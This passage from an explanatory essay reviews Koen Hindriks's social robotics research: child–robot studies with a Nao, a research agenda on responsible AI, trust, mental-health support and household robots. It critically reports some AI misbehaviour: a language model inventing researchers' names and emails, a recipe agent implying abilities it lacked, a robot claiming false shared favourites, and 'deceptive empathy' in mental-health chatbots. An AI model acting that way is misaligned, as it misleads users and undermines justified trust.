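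In another of their cases, which involved tests of a robot for public transport, a language model answered questions about the experiment by inventing research questions and the names and email addresses of researchers. Prompting it not to make things up did not solve the problem, and the team went back to having a person type the answers. An agent that uses a language model to describe itself could misstate its own abilities just as fluently.

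Readers cannot learn from vignettes how often a failure happens, and researchers choose which vignettes to include. Axelsson and colleagues accept this and want vignettes to supplement measurements, for instance in a paper's supporting material. That seems an easy improvement, particularly when researchers would otherwise exclude a failed session and report only that there were technical problems.

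### Enjoying a robot and relying on it

A person relies on a robot appropriately if they accept its help when it is right and check or overrule it when it is wrong. How much they enjoy talking to the robot does not measure this. In the third restaurant conversation, a guest orders for a friend who cannot eat gluten, and may find the robot charming without noticing that it has recorded the wrong dish. The proactive robot's warning that it might mishear could make guests more careful, or its polite introduction could make them less careful.

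Higher trust would not settle the question either, because trusting an unreliable robot is a mistake. Reimann and colleagues adopt a definition of transparency that calls for "appropriate" understanding and trust, but their questionnaire measured only how much people trusted the robot.

The recipe agent's replies could mislead users even when they were meant to be helpful. If someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, the agent would filter for carrots and might also mention winter in its reply, although it could not filter by season. Reimann and colleagues acknowledge that users could take this as a sign that it had followed the whole request. Conversely, when the agent did not read a recipe aloud as asked, one participant still would not conclude that it lacked the function, because it might have misheard.

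To test appropriate reliance, researchers would need an agent that sometimes makes planned mistakes. They could have the waiter read back a wrong order in a fixed share of conversations, then compare how often guests talking to each version correct the mistake and how often they question an order that was right.

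## Hindriks's stated views on responsible collaboration

In the research agenda that Hindriks signed with 25 others in 2020, Akata and colleagues also warn that users may overestimate the range of a system's expertise and deploy it for tasks it cannot do, with potentially catastrophic results. They want human experts in the loop to prevent this. The agenda is probably the most detailed statement on responsible AI with Hindriks's name on it, but it is a joint text.

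### Values in the research agenda

Akata and colleagues distinguish ethical reasoning about AI systems from ethical reasoning by them. People reason about a system when they decide what it may do and who is liable if it causes harm. Ethical reasoning by the systems themselves would require value-aware agents.

The agenda's discussion of reasoning about systems mostly concerns liability. Akata and colleagues want lawyers and computer scientists to agree on concepts that are easy to confuse. For example, a legal person, such as a company, need not be a moral agent, and a machine can act autonomously without being conscious. Akata and colleagues list several possible remedies, including strict liability for manufacturers (liability without fault), reversing the burden of proof and compulsory certification, but do not choose between them.

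They call reasoning by systems even more controversial. One approach is to translate a well-known moral theory into a program. Another is to let users tell the system their norms and values while it is running, so that ethical decisions emerge from the interaction. The argument for the second approach is that the right way to support someone with a personal or intimate technology depends heavily on context. Someone might want a spoken reminder to take their medication when they are alone but not when they have visitors, and a designer could hardly foresee every such preference.

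A system that keeps learning from its users can learn something unsafe. Akata and colleagues describe three ways to limit this: building the limits into the rewards that drive learning, writing them as explicit rules, or restricting what the system may try out. Each probably has a drawback. A large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty, and someone has to think of each explicit rule in advance. Akata and colleagues also want systems to keep track of their own changes, so that people can find out why a system made a particular decision at a particular time. They do not say how much adaptivity is worth giving up for safety.

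They also don't say how to settle conflicts between values. They refer to "design for values" methods and to research on identifying and aligning the possibly conflicting values of everyone involved. They add that turning abstract values into concrete design requirements needs more work. Letting users express their values at runtime doesn't solve this problem, because it works best when only one person's values matter.

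One of the agenda's scenarios shows the difficulty. A robot dog stays with a teenage leukaemia patient around the clock, answers simple questions and passes medical ones on to staff. It also monitors the teenager's mood and advises the specialists on it. The teenager might tell the dog to keep a bad night secret, but the doctors would want to know about it. Akata and colleagues do not discuss whose wishes should prevail. That is understandable in a research agenda, but a hospital would need an answer before using the dog.

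### The classroom robot and the study of 75 children

In the agenda's education scenario, a remedial teacher, an educational therapist and a small humanoid robot called Nao together design a learning programme for a child with learning difficulties. The robot suggests changes based on its own observations. This is close to Hindriks's own work. In May 2020 he told IO+ that his company adapted the Nao for classrooms and that his research included a maths robot for children who struggle with arithmetic. He also said that a robot could detect a wrong answer but had great difficulty working out what had gone wrong. The robot in the scenario would need that ability to give a teacher useful advice.

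The agenda also cites *A Child and a Robot Getting Acquainted* (Ligthart, Fernhout and colleagues, 2019), a paper Hindriks co-authored about an experiment on first meetings between children and a robot. In the experiment, 75 children from two Dutch primary schools each spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot. The researchers were developing a robot for children with cancer and tested it in schools first to spare the patients. A research programme on technology for oncology funded the work, not Hybrid Intelligence. VU's online record links the paper to a childhood cancer project with Hindriks as principal investigator.

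Speech recognition worked poorly for children, so the robot asked questions in pairs, a closed one followed by an open one. It might ask which of three countries a child would choose for a holiday, and then why. It used the first answer but did not process the second. It only detected when the child had finished talking, and then replied with encouragement or an invented story about itself, such as one about a dog it knew. Children answered 98% of the closed questions and 88% of the open ones.

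If the robot failed to recognise an answer twice, the child could answer by pressing a button on the robot's foot. With this backup, the robot eventually got an answer to every question it needed to process. But the backup only helped when the robot detected a problem. The robot misheard 71 of 812 answers, or almost one per child. The most common reaction, in about a third of these cases, was to adopt the robot's wrong answer and carry on.

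Ligthart and colleagues point out that the robot might then personalise later conversations with false information. This is a small example of the conflict between adaptivity and safety, since a robot that remembered nothing about the child could not repeat the mistake. Asking the child to confirm each answer would help, but perhaps not enough, because a child who defers to the robot may also confirm a wrong answer.

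The researchers also compared a calmer robot with a more energetic one. Children made an average of 27.3 personal statements to the calmer robot and 22.0 to the more energetic one, and their statements to the calmer robot were more intimate. The researchers expected extraverted children to open up more to the more energetic robot and introverted children to the calmer one, but both groups told the calmer robot more. The children did not see the two robots as differing in extraversion.

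It is hard to tell what made the calmer robot work better, because the two versions differed in ten settings, from the speed of their gestures to the order of the activities. The calmer robot also waited longer before it replied, which by itself would give children more time to talk.

### People as a model for social machines

Hindriks's individual statements come mainly from interviews and university publicity, not from programme events. The *How Smart Should Educational Robots Become?* episode of the podcast Hybrid Society has a closer connection to the programme, since van Harmelen and Jonker co-host the series, but its guest was Mike Ligthart, not Hindriks.

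On the undated page where it quotes Hindriks on dual process theory, VU Amsterdam also gives a practical reason for his research. People and robots that understand each other better can cooperate better, so patient robot assistants could support teachers and care workers. A theory of human thought can help guide a robot's design even if the robot doesn't think like a person.

Hindriks took the same approach in his 2020 interview with IO+, where he said that making machines social first requires knowing exactly how people do it. The Dutch newspaper NRC (2025), however, concluded that a social robot does not have to be human-like at all, in an article about a four-year research programme on theatre and robotics in which VU took part. One performer in the programme had worked out which notes each joint of an industrial robot arm could produce and used them as the arm's voice.

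Hindriks's position seems to have become more flexible. In *Getting acquainted*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) studied how people get to know each other as a way to learn what children need from a robot. But they wrote that the robot need not meet those needs as a person would, and that it is better to use the robot's own strengths. The buttons on the Nao's feet are a good example, because no person solves a communication problem that way.

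Hindriks gave his inaugural lecture at VU, *De Robot Dialogen* ("The Robot Dialogues"), on 4 October 2019, two months after NWO awarded the Hybrid Intelligence grant. The announcement, reproduced in Entropymag's *Inaugural Lecture*, lists the questions he planned to discuss, including whether conversations with robots will ever compare with human ones, how to measure their quality, and how important it is that robots actually understand what we say. His experiment that spring had partly answered the last question. Children gave long answers to a robot that understood none of what they said, so a robot can get children talking without understanding them, although it does need to understand them to give useful help.

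### Friendship with a robot

VU Amsterdam's *Societal role of AI* (2024) summarises an interview that Hindriks gave to NEMO Kennislink, a Dutch popular science site. He said one advantage of humanoid robots is that people do not fear being judged by them. But he also said that robots are still bad at recognising emotions and that it is impossible to build an empathic relationship with one. In his view, a robot cannot truly be a friend or a teacher, and trying to make it one "should not be the goal at all".

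Poor emotion recognition is a limit of current technology that better sensors and models could remove, so it does not show that robots can *never* be friends. That claim needs an argument of principle, for instance that friendship requires someone who can care about you in return. The summary contains no such argument, but it is only a few sentences long and Hindriks may have given one in the interview. His view that friendship should not be the goal is a value judgement, which he could hold even if robots read emotions perfectly.

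He held much the same view before the programme existed. In December 2016, in TU Delft's *A robot friend for ill children*, he said the hospital robot was not meant to replace a human friend and called it "essentially an interactive cuddly toy". But he also named empathy and becoming friends with the robot among the project's seven challenges, and hoped parents would be happy that their child had made friends with a robot. Together, these statements suggest that he wanted children to enjoy the robot's company without giving up human company. He was more optimistic about empathy in 2016 than in 2024.

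His research is also somewhat at odds with the 2024 remark. In the 2019 study, one reason for asking open questions was that a robot that asks only closed ones has a relationship of power with the child instead of a friendship. In 2022, Ligthart and colleagues reported similarities between how children form relationships with robots and with people. More intimate disclosures predicted a better start to the relationship, and speech recognition errors made disclosures less intimate.

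Anouk Neerincx, who studied robots in youth healthcare for a doctorate at Utrecht, found something similar. The title of Utrecht University's *A robot as a buddy in healthcare?* includes the words "Children really see it as a friend". A child can see a robot as a friend without the robot being one, so this does not refute Hindriks. But designers have to deal with the attachment even if they never aimed for friendship, for example by deciding how the robot says goodbye when a child leaves hospital for good.

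The robot's honesty also matters. Ligthart and colleagues defend its invented stories by saying that children generally know they are fake and play along. This is plausible for a story about a dog jumping into a river, but less convincing when the robot says "That's my favorite too!", because the robot has no favourites and the child may take the reply as a sign that they have something in common.

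Privacy is a related problem. Hindriks has repeatedly said that people feel less judged by robots. In 2016 he suggested they might be more honest with a robot because it can do less with what they tell it. That reason no longer applies if the robot remembers everything and reports to the doctors, as the agenda's robot dog does.

### Emotion recognition and mental health support

In May 2020 Hindriks hoped that within three years robots would respond to social cues and handle the emotional side of a conversation better. His complaint in January 2024 suggests that progress had been slower than he hoped. Language models have since made it much easier for a machine to respond sensibly when people put their feelings into words, but reading feelings from a face or posture is a different task. *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), for example, leaves body language to future work. This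 supports Hindriks's claim as it applies to robots that have to watch people, though the paper did not measure how accurately a robot recognises emotions.

The limitation matters for safety. In 2016 Hindriks described a bedroom robot that could alert a child's parents if the child needed human contact. To do that, the robot would have to notice that the child was upset, even when the child did not say so.

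Hindriks returned to the subject in April 2026 in a survey and position paper with ten co-authors. *Aligning Human-AI-Interaction Trust for Mental Health Support* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use "trustworthy" too loosely. AI researchers tend to check whether a system is robust, explainable and safe, while therapists care whether its responses are appropriate and empathic and whether users are better off in the long run. The paper proposes a framework with three layers of trust, oriented to people, the AI and the interaction between them, and uses it to review how researchers evaluate such systems. Its abstract does not connect the work to Hybrid Intelligence.

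Sun and colleagues conclude that critical gaps exist between what language researchers measure and what real mental health settings require. Hindriks's restaurant experiment has a smaller version of this problem, because it measured trust but not whether the trust was justified.

Empathy is a difficult criterion because a system could score well on it by imitating a relationship that, according to Hindriks, cannot exist. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in conversational AI, treats warmth as potentially helpful in low-stakes coaching but as a fault in mental health support if it produces "deceptive empathy or false intimacy". This objection is stronger than one based on poor emotion recognition, since better technology would make the false intimacy more convincing.

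The research agenda calls for human experts in the loop, but *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), drawing on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, concludes that such oversight is not feasible at the scale needed. It instead proposes preventive design, monitoring during conversations and continuous evaluation, with human expertise concentrated where it matters most. This is compatible with the agenda if "in the loop" means only that experts decide which tasks a system is fit for, but if it means that someone checks every reply, there are too few clinicians to meet the agenda's demand.

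### Household robots

Hindriks's most recent public comments are about humanoid robots for the home. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* interviewed him about them for an article on 10 January 2026, just after the CES technology show, and he also wrote about them on LinkedIn. According to VU Amsterdam's *The household robots are coming* (2026), he finds the technology impressive but argues that the timelines, economics and practical realities "don't add up yet".

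He was responding to ambitious claims such as LG's. The company presented a robot called CLOiD as part of its vision of a "zero labor home" and said it could empty dishwashers, fold laundry and do light cooking, as PYMNTS's *AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Living Room* (2026) reported. Reporters at the show were less impressed. Robots there did pour coffee and fold laundry, but very slowly, according to The Star's *Humanoid robots pour coffee, fold laundry at CES. Painfully slowly* (2026). Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) called the robots' usefulness an open question and described one humanoid twitching through a preprogrammed wave.

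His doubts about timelines and cost also have some support. Jason Corso (2026), a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan, noted that people have been hearing big promises about such robots since the 1960s. BGR's *Will Humanoid Robots Take Over Your Smart Home?* reported that companies and a few early adopters had received the first humanoids, but that the robots were not cheap and their software was unfinished. All of this is commentary on demonstrations from eleven months ago. A proper test of Hindriks's claim would need data on how often a robot fails in an ordinary home and what each hour of useful work costs.

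A robot that takes all afternoon to fold the laundry could still be useful to someone who is out at work, so slowness alone is not a decisive objection. Bram Vanderborght similarly argues in an opinion piece for the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that even limited abilities can be valuable at home, though he expects gradual progress rather than a sudden "ChatGPT moment" for robots. He was not replying to Hindriks, and the two may not disagree much, since Hindriks's objection concerns how soon and how cheaply the robots will arrive.

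Hindriks is similarly cautious about robots in shops, a subject he has studied. He co-wrote *Sociale robots in de winkel* (Verhagen, van de Sanden and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch booklet for retailers with chapters on whether a social robot suits a particular shop and why robots have not yet succeeded as wine advisers in supermarkets.

In 2020, Hindriks described to IO+ a kitchen assistant far more modest than LG's. His group was developing it for a smart speaker with a screen, and it would guide people through a recipe as they cooked. It needs no arms, so it avoids most of the cost and the mechanical problems. It is also a better fit than a "zero labor home" for the programme's aim of extending what people can do. It still has to understand what the cook says over kitchen noise.
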